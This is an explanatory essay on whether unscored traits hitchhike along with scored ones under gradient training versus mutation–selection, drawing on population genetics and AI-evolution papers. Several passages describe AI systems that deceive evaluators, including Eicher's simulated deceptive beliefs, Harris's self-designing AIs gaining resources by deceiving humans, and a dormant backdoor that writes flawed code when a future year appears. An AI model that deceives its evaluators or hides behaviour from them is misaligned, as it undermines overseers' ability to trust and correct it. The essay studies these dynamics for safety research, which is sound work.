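# Do traits an evaluator cannot see get carried along by gradient training, as they do under mutation and selection?

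## The question, and what it means for a trait to be invisible

In evolution and machine learning, a trait hitchhikes when selection or training on something else changes it. Breeders have long known this effect. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) retell the case in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* because they think something similar happens when developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for one quality and get others with it.

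Whether traits an evaluator cannot see get carried along depends on the training method. In simulations that copy AI models, mutate the copies and select among them, unscored traits change by chance or spread along with scored ones. But developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, and these findings may not hold there.

### Training by gradient and training by mutation

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. The formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training is the search for values that make the outputs good. Gradient descent needs a loss for this: a single number, computed from the outputs on training examples, that is lower the better the outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is a slope,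 the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly and all the others stayed where they were. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its own slope:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the i-th parameter, L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The program then recomputes the slopes at the new point and takes another step, often repeating this many thousands of times.

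Suppose a network has one parameter, u, its output is u, and the right output is 1. The loss L = ½(u − 1)² has slope u − 1. At u = 0 the slope is −1, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves u to 0.1. There the slope is −0.9, so the next step moves u to 0.19, and the steps keep shrinking as u approaches 1. In practice, developers compute the slopes on a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes them noisy estimates (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). Reinforcement learning aims to increase a reward rather than reduce a loss, but gradient-based methods still adjust each parameter by a slope.

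A mutation–selection loop needs no gradients. It scores each network in a population, discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes to their parameters, and repeats the process with the copies. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies a loop of this general sort to simulated models, each represented as a set of beliefs. Such loops differ somewhat from natural evolution. Midler and Vazquez (2026) point out that biological evolution acts on the genes that produce a brain, which then does its own learning, whereas a genetic algorithm in deep learning optimises the network directly for the task.

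The evaluator is whatever does the scoring in either procedure, whether a loss function, a reward, a test or a human judge. The procedures differ in how the score affects the parameters. Selection keeps or discards a candidate with all its traits, while a gradient step adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss.

### The disputed claim

One reply in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]* (2023), a thread for beginners' questions on the forum LessWrong, lists differences between evolution and gradient descent. It lists sex, genetic hitchhiking and junk DNA as found only in evolution, whereas gradient descent has parameters that vary continuously and can adjust all of them at once. The writer made the list off the top of their head and thought that none of it affected the analogy they cared about, in which both processes produce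 agents that score well but do not necessarily want what the scorer intended. There is still a real argument behind the list. If hitchhiking happens because selection keeps or discards whole candidates, then a procedure that adjusts each parameter according to its own effect on the loss should leave no room for it. A parameter with no effect on the loss has a slope of zero, so the step leaves it unchanged.

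Comparisons of gradient training with mutation and selection suggest different answers. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows analytically that when mutations are very small, one form of training by random mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise and leaves plain gradient descent. So, at least in that limit, it is hard to see how hitchhiking could occur under only one of the two procedures.

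The Alignment Forum post *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* gives an example where the two methods behave differently. A network contains two identical copies of a component, and its output becomes useless whenever the copies differ. Random mutation will almost never change both copies in the same way, so nearly every mutant with a change in either one scores badly and dies out. Gradient descent changes both copies together, because the direction of steepest descent is the one along which they stay identical. This does not contradict Whitelam and colleagues outright, since their result concerns vanishingly small mutations and the post's network fails abruptly when the copies differ even slightly. The example also concerns the protection of a component from change, whereas hitchhiking is change that was not selected for. Neither work settles what happens to a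 trait that the evaluator leaves out.

### What "invisible" can mean

Soubki and colleagues use "trait" to mean any general property of a model's inputs and outputs that can be measured as a number, such as how long its answers are or how often it agrees with the user. They also count internal properties, such as how strongly some feature of the network is active. A trait is evaluator-invisible if it does not itself enter the evaluator's score. This can happen for quite different reasons.

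A trait can be invisible because it never shows on the inputs the evaluator scores. Imagine a model that writes sound code except when the prompt mentions a certain future year. If no training prompt mentions that year, the model's outputs match those of one that always writes sound code. No evaluator, however careful, could penalise this dormant behaviour, because it never appears in the scored outputs.

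A trait can also be invisible because the evaluator does not score it, even though it appears in every scored output. If a program checks only the final number of an arithmetic answer, the score does not depend on whether the working above it is chatty or terse. The developer could start scoring this trait at any time.

An evaluator may also ignore a trait that is correlated with something it does reward. Soubki and colleagues built a case of this kind. They gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from a user, and rewarded the model only for being correct, not for agreeing with the user. When the suggestions are right nine times in ten, answers that agree with them are correct far more often than answers that don't, so they get more reward. When the suggestions are right only one time in ten, which is worse than guessing among four options,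 the correlation reverses. The correlation therefore depends on both the trait and the training data, and a developer cannot determine it from the reward rule alone.

In all of these cases, the loss may still change when the trait changes. A trait is loss-invisible only if a small change in it does not affect the training loss, even indirectly, which is a much stricter condition. In the arithmetic example, if the model needs its written working to reach the right number, terser working leads to more wrong answers. The loss then rises even though nobody scored the length, because the length affects the answers that the evaluator scores.

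The link can also run through shared parameters, even if the trait has no causal influence on the score. The model with the dormant flaw in its code never shows the flaw in training. Yet if the parameters that recognize the future year also help the model read dates in ordinary prompts, changing them changes its ordinary outputs and therefore the loss. One can find out whether a trait is evaluator-invisible by reading the scoring rule, but has to measure the network to find out whether it is loss-invisible.

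The question matters most when the unscored trait is harmful. A developer who cannot score a behaviour, because it lies dormant or because no test covers it, cannot train it away directly and has to guess how training on other things will affect it. If unscored traits stay where they are, no amount of ordinary training will remove or worsen a flaw present at the start. If they decay, more training is a partial remedy. If they wander, two models trained from the same starting point can end up different, so a clean result for one is weak evidence about the other. If they can hitchhike, a sensible reward can make a model worse. Soubki and colleagues worry about this last possibility, writing that reinforcement learning "can silently amplify undesirable traits", and want safety evaluations to follow such traits throughout training as well as at the end.

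### Drift, linkage and pleiotropy

In population genetics, a trait can change without being selected for. One way is genetic drift, which is random change in the frequencies of gene variants from one generation to the next. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* sets out the standard model, in which a population has a fixed size N and each new generation is a random draw, with replacement, from the one before. Some variants leave more descendants by chance, and over time variants disappear. The random changes in frequency are smaller when N is larger. Applied to AI models, drift means undirected random change in a trait that nothing selects for or against.

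Hitchhiking, by contrast, has a cause, but the cause is something other than the trait itself. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh named genetic hitchhiking, according to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*. They described how a favourable mutation, as it takes over a population, changes the frequencies of neutral variants near it. The mechanism is linkage, in which separate genes for two traits are inherited together because they happen to be in the same lineage. Recombination, the reshuffling of parental chromosomes in sexual reproduction, limits how much of the genome is carried along. In bacteria and other organisms without recombination, the spread of one favourable mutation can eliminate variation across a whole chromosome. Similarly, when a program copies a whole network, every other parameter is copied along with the best one.

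The other mechanism is pleiotropy, in which the same gene affects both traits, so recombination cannot separate them. Its effects can look much like those of linkage, and theorists have sometimes treated tight linkage as nearly equivalent to pleiotropy. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, tested this with simulated populations of 5,000 individuals over 50,000 generations. Some runs had 120 genes that each affected two traits, and others had 120 pairs of neighbouring genes, with one gene in each pair for each trait. Even with no recombination inside the pairs, linkage maintained a weaker genetic correlation between the traits than pleiotropy did, and the difference grew as mutations became rarer. One mutation in a pleiotropic gene can shift both traits, whereas a linked pair needs a mutation in each gene.

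The counterpart of a pleiotropic gene in a network is a parameter that affects both the scored output and the unscored trait. Linkage requires rival candidates and an evaluator that selects among them as wholes, but a single network on a single gradient run has no rivals. In strict biological usage, "genetic hitchhiking" refers only to linkage, and the forum list could be literally correct in that sense. Both mechanisms matter to someone who wants to know whether training will alter a trait, so "hitchhiking" in the broad sense covers both.

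### A toy model

Two parameters are enough to keep these possibilities apart. Call them u and h, and give the network a scored output y and an unscored trait z:

y = u

z = h + k·u

L = ½(y − 1)²

Training starts from u = 0 and h = 0.5. The scored half is the earlier one-parameter network, whose correct output is 1. The number k is fixed during training and sets how much u, which feeds into the output, also feeds into the trait. Since z does not appear in L, the trait is evaluator-invisible for any k. Since u starts at 0, the trait starts at 0.5 for any k, so any later difference in the trait between values of k must come from training.

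When k = 0, the trait has its own parameter, h. The smallest parameter change that raises z from 0.5 to 0.6 is adding 0.1 to h, which leaves the loss at 0.5. The trait is therefore loss-invisible, and h is what the neural network literature calls a flat direction, meaning that the loss does not change along it.

Now let k = 1. The smallest change that raises z from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to both u and h. That moves y to 0.05, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.451. The scoring rule still does not include the trait, but the trait is no longer loss-invisible. The two are only partly linked, because a change in h alone would still shift z without changing the loss. The usual measure of how closely the trait and the loss are linked is the inner product of their gradients, called the gradient coupling.

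The model is crude. It has no inputs, so it cannot distinguish a dormant trait from one that is displayed but not scored. In both cases z is missing from L, and only k matters. The model does distinguish pleiotropy, which is k ≠ 0, from linkage. Linkage can arise even when k = 0, in a population of copies with small random differences, because the copy that happens to have the best value of u also has some value of h, and selecting that copy keeps both values.

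Successful training by either procedure brings y from 0 to about 1. The open questions are where z ends up, both when k is zero and when it is not, and whether adding noise and weight decay to training changes the answer. Weight decay is a common rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

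## What mutation–selection models predict for unscored traits

Under mutation and selection, an unscored trait that has a lasting statistical association with a favoured trait becomes more common if the association is positive and less common if it is negative. If there is no such association, the unscored trait's average over many populations stays the same, although in any single population it may spread to every member or disappear. Population geneticists worked out both cases decades before anyone applied them to AI models.

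### Drift and fixation

Suppose a fraction p of a population of N has a trait that does not affect reproduction. Under drift alone, the expected fraction in the next generation is still p, but the actual fraction has variance p(1 − p)/N. For N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is about one percentage point. Each generation is drawn from the one before it, so the changes accumulate. *Structural Drift*, which applies this theory to sequential learning, describes the fractions 0 and 1 as absorbing states, because copying alone cannot move a population away from either. A trait that every member has is said to have reached fixation.

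The final fraction can only be 1 or 0, and its expected value is still p, so the trait reaches fixation with probability p.

Selection shifts these odds. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, starts from the observation that the success of a mutant gene depends on chance as well as selection, and studies u(p), the probability that a variant now at frequency p eventually takes over. For organisms with one copy of each gene, *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives Kimura's formula as

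u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where s is the variant's relative advantage in reproduction, so that s = 0.01 means 1% more offspring. As s approaches zero, u(p) approaches p, the neutral result. In a population of 100, a variant with a 1% advantage and a starting frequency of 10% takes over about 21% of the time. In a population of 1,000 it does so 86% of the time. But if only one member of the 1,000 has the variant at first, it takes over just 2% of the time. Chance eliminates most favourable mutations while they are still rare.

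### Selective sweeps

When a favourable mutation does take over, biologists call its rise a selective sweep.

In a clonal population, members reproduce by exact copying. If 10% of them have an unscored trait, and a favourable mutation arises in one random member and spreads to the whole population, the trait has a 10% chance of spreading with it and a 90% chance of disappearing. The expected final frequency is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as the starting frequency. The variance of the final frequency is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the largest possible for a frequency with that mean and a thousand times the variance that one generation of drift produces in a population of 1,000.

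So the trait gets carried along in the one population in ten where it happened to be in the lineage that took over, but its average frequency across populations doesn't change. An experimenter who ran a single population and saw the trait climb from 10% to 100% while scores rose could easily conclude that the evaluator rewards it. Only repeated runs would show that the trait dies out in the other nine.

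Recombination weakens the effect. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, consider a favourable gene B with advantage s and, at a neighbouring position, two neutral variants, A and a. B first appears on a chromosome that has a. If recombination never separates the two positions, A disappears when B takes over. If it separates them with a small probability c per generation, some copies of B end up beside A, and A survives at a fraction of its former frequency that is roughly

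(c/s) · ln N

as long as this fraction is small. In a population of a million with s = 0.01, A keeps only 1.4% of its original frequency when c is 1 in 100,000, about 13% when c is 1 in 10,000 and about half when c is 5 in 10,000. (The approximation is too high by then, and the half comes from the exact calculation.)

They also simulated the process with 200 individuals, half of which had A. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.01, B died out by chance in 70 attempts and took over in 17. A vanished in 7 of those 17. When c was 0.05, B took over 13 times and A survived every time. A program that copies whole networks has c = 0.

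Large populations preserve neutral variation for less time than the drift formula suggests. Maynard Smith and Haigh wanted to explain why species with very different population sizes have similar amounts of genetic variation. If drift alone removed neutral variation, raising the population from 10⁴ to 10⁸ would make it last 10,000 times longer. With sweeps included, they estimated that it would last only about 4 times longer. The biologists Tomoko Ohta and Motoo Kimura disputed the importance of the effect. Haigh and Maynard Smith (1976) replied in *The hitch-hiking effect* that they had no serious quarrel with the mathematics but did not accept the conclusion. Gillespie (2000), in *Genetic drift in an infinite population. The pseudohitchhiking model*, later showed that a series of sweeps makes the frequency of a closely linked neutral gene fluctuate much as it would under drift, even in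 a very large population where drift itself is weak.

Data from fruit flies fit this picture. *Molecular Population Genetics* reports less variation in parts of the fly genome where recombination is rare. Yet *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* reports that the average genetic distance between *Drosophila melanogaster* and its sibling species hardly depended on recombination, as one would expect from the 10% example. Sweeps make neutral variants fix or vanish sooner, but they do not change a variant's chance of eventually fixing, so they should not change the long-run rate at which neutral differences build up.

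### Traits correlated with fitness

A trait with a lasting association behaves differently. The standard tool here is an equation from the geneticist Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of trait averages in the population, and Δz̄ is its change over one generation. The list β gives how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. Lande and Price (1989), in *Genetic Correlations and Maternal Effect Coefficients Obtained from Offspring-Parent Regression*, stress that predicting the response to selection requires the covariances as well as the variances, and that the usual estimates from family resemblance are biased when selection has already acted on the parents.

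Take a scored trait, numbered 1, and an unscored one, numbered 2. Fitness does not depend directly on the unscored trait, so β₂ = 0 and the equation reduces to

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁

With G₁₁ = 1, G₁₂ = 0.3 and β₁ = 0.2, the scored trait rises by 0.2 in a generation and the unscored trait by 0.06. If G₁₂ is −0.3 instead, the unscored trait falls by 0.06. Repeated runs will agree on the direction, because it comes from the covariance and owes nothing to which individual had a lucky mutation. Over many generations the prediction gets less reliable, since selection uses up variation and G changes. (The Price equation, an identity that splits a trait's average change into a selection term and a transmission term, contains the same kind of covariance and does not need G to be constant.)

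Sweeps and correlated responses both move an unscored trait through its covariance with a scored one. Even if two traits have no underlying association, a finite population will show some covariance between them by chance. Among 100 individuals, a chance correlation of about 0.1 in either direction is typical. Selection acts on this chance covariance exactly as it would on a lasting one, so the unscored trait moves. The sign of chance covariance is random, so the movement cancels out over many populations. Movement caused by pleiotropy does not cancel, because new mutations keep producing covariance of the same sign.

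In the two-parameter toy model, the scored output is y = u and the unscored trait is z = h + k·u. Suppose mutation has spread u and h independently through a population, each with variance V. Then y has variance V, and its covariance with z is kV. Lande's equation therefore predicts that for every unit by which selection raises the average y, the average z rises by k. If k = 0, the expected z stays at 0.5, and any change in a single population comes from the values of h that its selected members happened to have. The network counterpart of G thus comes from the parameters that traits share.

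### Eicher's simulated models

In Eicher's simulation, every belief b that a model holds has an alignment signal a(b), which determines how well it does on a test, and a true value v(b), which represents its actual effect on the world. In the simplest version, both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

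The evaluator asks a set of questions, and each question activates some of a model's beliefs. A model's score on a question is the average signal of the activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly each one is active. If a question activates two beliefs equally, with signals of 0.8 and −0.2, the score is 0.3. The model's fitness F is its average score over the questions that activate at least one of its beliefs. True value never enters, so it is an evaluator-invisible trait, and Eicher describes the set-up as a "neutral" model in Kimura's sense. The probability that model i becomes a parent is

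pᵢ = exp(β(Fᵢ − F_max)) / Σⱼ exp(β(Fⱼ − F_max))

In this formula β is a single number for the strength of selection, unlike Lande's β, which is a list. At β = 1, a model that scores 0.1 above another is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce, and at β = 15 it is about 4.5 times as likely.

Eicher built the simulation up through five levels and ran each setting 50 times. At Level 0, offspring are exact copies of their parents and the test never changes. Mean final fitness stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the value of ρ, but mean true value rose from −0.028 at ρ = 0 (standard deviation 0.120 across runs) to 0.398 at ρ = 1 (standard deviation 0.057).

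Both results match the theory. When ρ = 0, true value is unrelated to the score, so it should scatter from run to run around an unchanged mean of zero. The standard error for 50 runs with that spread is about 0.017, so −0.028 is within two standard errors of zero. When ρ = 1, signal and value are the same number, and value rises as far as fitness does. Selection strength mainly affected how fast populations settled. As Eicher raised β to 15, they settled almost at once, but the mean final value over all settings of β stayed between 0.174 and 0.227. With no mutation, selection can only pick among the models present at the start.

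The share of deceptive beliefs at ρ = 0 looks more alarming. It ended at 0.347, with a standard deviation of 0.052. For the starting share Eicher derives

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 0.25 when ρ = 0. So the share rose by more than a third even though the test was blind to true value. But "deceptive" includes a positive signal by definition, and the test rewards positive signals directly. Suppose selection raises the average signal to 0.4, about the final fitness, and leaves true value alone. Around 66% of beliefs would then have a positive signal instead of half. Half of those would have a negative value, which gives a deceptive share of 0.33, close to what Eicher found. Beliefs with a positive signal and a positive value should become more common to the same extent. At ρ = 0, then, ordinary selection on the visible half of the definition is enough to explain the rise, and nothing suggests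 that selection favoured harm.

Level 1 varied β and ρ together. When ρ was below 0.6, stronger selection was associated with slightly lower true value. Eicher suggests, as something to follow up, that stronger selection was driving more deceptive beliefs to fixation, but the effect was too weak to show in the deceptive share.

#### Clusters of beliefs

Level 2 replaces the single distribution with three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 in both value and signal, neutral ones average 0.1 in value and 0.2 in signal, and deceptive ones average −0.7 in value and 0.7 in signal. Eicher reports as "a troubling result" that the final deceptive ratio was 0.318 when 0.1 of the initial beliefs were deceptive, and 0.553 when 0.5 were.

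However, the 0.1 is the share of beliefs drawn from one cluster, while the 0.318 counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster will contribute many such beliefs because it lies close to zero on both scales. For instance, if each cluster had a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between signal and value within it, and the other two clusters split the remaining 0.9 equally, the deceptive ratio would be about 0.26 before any selection. A rise from there to 0.318 would be modest.

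True value is more informative because the evaluator never sees any part of it. True value crossed zero when the deceptive cluster supplied about 0.3 of the beliefs, a setting Eicher describes as equal proportions of all three clusters. Lande's covariance explains why. The test scores benign and deceptive beliefs equally, and both above neutral ones, so the effect on true value depends on which of the two is more common. On the same assumptions, the covariance between signal and value is about +0.04 when the deceptive share is 0.1, nearly zero when the three clusters are equal, and about −0.03 when the deceptive share is 0.5. Selection can therefore raise or lower the unseen trait depending on the mix of beliefs in the population, even when the evaluator and the kinds of belief stay the same.

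#### Mutation and the "piggy back" explanation

At Level 3, offspring sometimes swap a belief for a random one from the pool of all possible beliefs. Eicher also introduces similarity-based activation. Each belief and each question has a random vector of 16 numbers, and a question activates a belief more strongly the better their vectors match. At β = 15, mutation alone raised final fitness from 0.698 to 0.962, similarity alone raised it to 0.712, and the two together raised it to 0.992.

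With mutation, true value fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. Eicher takes this as a sign that mutation lets selection support deceptive beliefs. But the drop is only 0.025, and the standard deviation between runs at Level 2 was around 0.125. If the spread at Level 3 was similar, then with 50 runs per setting, the drop is about as large as its standard error.

Eicher proposes that similarity-based activation, combined with mutation, lets beliefs with a low alignment signal "piggy back" on beliefs with a high one, and compares this to genetic linkage. This is the paper's most direct claim about hitchhiking, but no experiment isolates it. The four conditions show how mutation and similarity affect average fitness, true value and the deceptive ratio, but not whether particular low-signal beliefs spread because they shared a model with high-signal ones. Linkage was also present from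 Level 0, since offspring inherited their parents' beliefs as a complete set. Similarity changes which beliefs a question activates, but not how beliefs are inherited. A direct test would compare how many low-signal beliefs survive with and without shuffling beliefs between parents at each generation, keeping everything else fixed. The explanation is plausible, because copying whole models must carry some low-signal beliefs along, but Eicher's results do not show how much of the outcome it accounts for.

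#### Changing the test

Level 4 compares a baseline with six scenarios. Eicher checked each difference with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap as large. He corrected the results for the 18 comparisons. Mutation alone raised fitness by 0.150, and correlated test questions raised it by 0.137. Changing how much of the belief space the test covered made no significant difference to fitness.

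In the dynamic-test scenario, the evaluator rewrote questions to target common deceptive beliefs. Fitness did not change significantly, and true value fell by 0.060, although such a test is meant to raise it. Eicher guesses that the targeting disrupts the population before it has adapted. In another scenario, the correlation between signal and value gradually rose, as it would if the evaluator were improving. This reduced the deceptive ratio by 0.044 and fitness by 0.101. True value rose by 0.048, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.059).

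The combined scenario included mutation, a dynamic test and an improving evaluator. True value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive ratio fell by 0.087, but fitness did not differ significantly from the baseline (a change of −0.006, p = 0.554), although Eicher concludes that all three measures improved significantly. Eicher calls the combined effect synergy. This is plausible, because mutation supplies new beliefs and a better evaluator makes selection more likely to keep the good ones. But Eicher acknowledges that no pairs of interventions were tested, so mutation with an improving evaluator might have done as well without the dynamic test.

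Eicher lists several simplifications. Beliefs are discrete and activate independently, every model has the same number of them, and their contributions to fitness add up. The beliefs' values are fixed from the start, except in part at Level 4. All evaluators judge the same way, and the initial distributions may not resemble those of real models. A very harmful belief never keeps a model out of the next generation, though it might if the harm were discovered.

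What mutation stands for matters more than any of these when applying the results to training. Eicher says it can represent fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further on people's judgements of its answers. In the simulation, a mutation replaces a belief at random and selection comes afterwards, whereas fine-tuning usually follows a gradient, so the change already has a direction. Eicher's own summary of the model is safer. It describes populations of models that compete for users and funding and pass on their data and designs. It leaves open what happens to a true value, or any other unscored trait, inside a single training run.

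### When the evaluator's mistake is what selection rewards

Not every model in which deception spreads involves hitchhiking. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. That allocation is the program's fitness. In one version of the model it has two parts,

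f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the human evaluators. Harris assumes that a program can have any amount of either and that successors inherit the two independently.

Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Under these assumptions, good designs never get lost, and average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach. Because capability and deception vary independently, the highest total fitness combines the maximum of each. Average fitness can converge to that total only if average capability and average deception both rise to their maximums.

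Deception spreads in Harris's model because it directly increases fitness, whereas true value in Eicher's simulation has no effect on fitness and changes only through its association with the signal. The remedies therefore differ. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective measures of performance instead of human judgement, which would stop rewarding the deception of human evaluators, although programs could still find ways to exploit the measures. Harris's argument depends on the independence assumption, because if deceiving people took effort away from real capability, a program might be unable to maximise both. The model also has no counterpart of recombination, since lines of descent do not exchange code.

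*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an evaluator that aims at the wrong target. Each individual chooses between two actions, and a lineage grows fastest if its members choose the first action with the same probability that the environment rewards it. An AI agent produces several variants of itself, an evaluator keeps the variant closest to a target, and the agent then learns to move towards it. If the environment rewards the first action with probability 0.6 but the target is 0.5, the agent converges on 0.5. Producing more variants only gets it there sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

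The population can still recover, because reproduction in this model depends on what happens in the environment and not on the evaluator's assessment. A second lineage already behaves correctly, and it gradually outgrows the misdirected one. The more the wrong target slows growth, the faster this correction happens. With a target of 0.5, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that the population's remaining loss eventually shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 25 generations. With a target of 0.59, that takes about 2,400 generations, because an evaluator that is only slightly wrong slows growth very little, so selection against the misdirected lineage is weak. Eicher's populations have no such correction, because the test score alone determines which models reproduce.

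## Training the same network by mutation and by gradient

Neither Eicher's models nor Harris's programs learn by gradient, so their results don't show whether gradient training would affect unscored traits differently. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same loss, once by mutation and once by gradient. In the simplest comparison, a parameter with no effect on the loss changes by zero on average under either procedure. Mutation adds random movement around that average, and experiments on language models have measured its size.

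### From small mutations to the gradient

Whitelam and colleagues study mutation in its barest form, with one network and no population. At each step the procedure adds an independent random number, with mean 0 and variance σ², to every parameter. It computes the resulting change in the loss, ΔL, and keeps the mutated network with probability

min(1, e^(−βΔL))

Otherwise it goes back to the old network. It therefore keeps every mutation that lowers the loss and some that raise it. As in Eicher's simulation, a single number, β, sets the strength of selection.

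To find the average movement, pair each mutation with its mirror image. Write ε for a mutation, a list with one random number per parameter. If ε is small and raises the loss by δ, then −ε lowers the loss by about δ, and the two are equally likely. The procedure always keeps −ε, but it keeps ε with a probability of only about 1 − βδ. If it kept both every time, their effects would cancel. The shortfall leaves an average movement of −½βδε for the pair, which points downhill. Since δ is the sum of each random number times the slope for its parameter, the average movement of parameter i over all mutations is

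−½β · Σⱼ E[εᵢεⱼ] · ∂L/∂θⱼ

where E means the average. The random numbers for different parameters are independent, so E[εᵢεⱼ] is zero unless i and j are the same parameter, in which case it is σ². Every slope drops out except the parameter's own:

dθᵢ/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∂L/∂θᵢ + ξᵢ(t)

Here t is the number of proposed mutations and ξᵢ is random noise with variance σ² per step. Without the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

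The result weakens the argument behind the forum list, which was that hitchhiking needs a procedure that keeps or discards whole candidates. Whitelam's procedure does that, yet on average it moves each parameter according to that parameter's own slope. Hitchhiking occurs only in the random variation around that average. A mutation that improves one parameter also changes all the others at random, and the procedure keeps the whole set of changes. For a parameter with zero slope, the changes are as likely to go up as down, so its average over many runs stays at the starting value while its variance grows to σ²t after t steps.

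Whitelam and colleagues also analyze the strictest kind of selection, which rejects any mutation that raises the loss. The average movement still points down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π) regardless of how steep the slope is. About half of all small mutations are rejected, so the noise variance is σ²/2 per step, and the variance of a parameter with zero slope grows half as fast as it would if every mutation were accepted.

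The toy model with k = 0, where u is the scored output and h the unscored trait, shows both effects. With σ = 0.001 and β = 100, the learning rate is 0.00005. After 100,000 proposed mutations, u averages 0.99 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average h is still 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.32. After another 100,000 mutations, the standard deviation of u is unchanged because the slope keeps pulling u back towards 1, while that of h has grown to 0.45 because nothing pulls h back. Gradient descent without noise also brings u close to 1, but it leaves h at exactly 0.5 in every run.

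The average over runs matches gradient descent exactly in this example because the slope, u − 1, is linear in u. In a real network, the average slope across runs can differ from the slope at their average position, so the match gets looser as the runs spread out. A developer who trains one model also gets a single noisy path rather than the average.

### How far the correspondence reaches

The acceptance rule hardly matters for the direction of the average step. Suppose a parent divides into a perfect copy and a mutant, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. For every mutation that points to one side of the gradient, an equally likely one points to the other side at the same angle and has the same effect on fitness. The sideways parts cancel, so the average successful mutation points along the gradient. The argument also applies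 to a population with recombination, as long as mutations are vanishingly small, fitness does not depend on who else is in the population, and every mutation eventually spreads to all members or disappears.

The equivalence is easy to overstate. When a procedure tests only very close points, equally in all directions, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any sensible method of this kind will follow the gradient on average. The methods can still differ in other ways, such as step length, because the symmetry argument determines only the direction. Plain gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes, whereas strict selection ignores steepness. A defender of the equivalence can reply that popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale their steps and still count as gradient methods.

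The difference in noise is harder to dismiss. Noise in gradient training comes mostly from the random choice of examples, and a single example can push two parameters in the same direction each time it is drawn, even if both have an average slope of zero. The two parameters then drift together, whereas independent mutations would leave them uncorrelated. Selection in an environment that changes between generations could also produce such correlations, but the proof assumes a fixed fitness function. The effect of finite-size mutations also depends on the curvature of the loss and on sudden cliffs in it, which is why the duplicated component in the Alignment Forum example withstands mutation but not gradient descent.

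Whitelam and colleagues limit their claim to a single network, and note that more complicated schemes, with communicating populations or changing architectures, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, consider a limited kind of population. Their procedure tests N random changes of a fixed small size separately and takes the best. They argue that, on a smooth loss with a nonzero gradient, the chosen change converges to the gradient step as N goes to infinity. With a finite N, it is the gradient step plus extra noise, which they compare to neutral drift.

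Populations of a practical size are far from that limit. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate how likely a random direction is to fall within a given angle of the gradient, and conclude that getting within 30 degrees is unrealistic with more than 100 parameters. By their formula, the chance at 100 parameters is below one in 10³⁰. Yet with 20 candidates per step, they trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy in 800 steps. A statistical test could not distinguish the directions of the helpful mutations from random ones. Mutation can evidently make progress without closely following the gradient, because a step needs only a small component along it. The rest of each step does little for the task but can change an unscored trait.

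### Averaging thirty mutants

Evolution strategies (ES) apply random mutation to large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first successful use of ES to adjust all the parameters of models with billions of them. Each step makes N trial copies of the model, usually 30, and adds a random list εᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, to the parameters of copy i. It scores each copy and converts the rewards to z-scores Zᵢ, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then it discards all the copies and moves the original by a weighted average of the random lists:

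θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size.

No copy survives, so ES does not select in the ordinary sense. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on small Sudoku puzzles. For long stretches, all 30 copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The random change made to each copy nearly always does damage, but it does less damage to copies that also moved in a useful direction, and the average gives those copies more weight. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best copy, after shrinking its change to the size of a normal step. The model still learned, though less well than with the average. Kucharavy and colleagues had argued that mixing mutations is unnecessary and probably harmful, but they tested a far smaller network.

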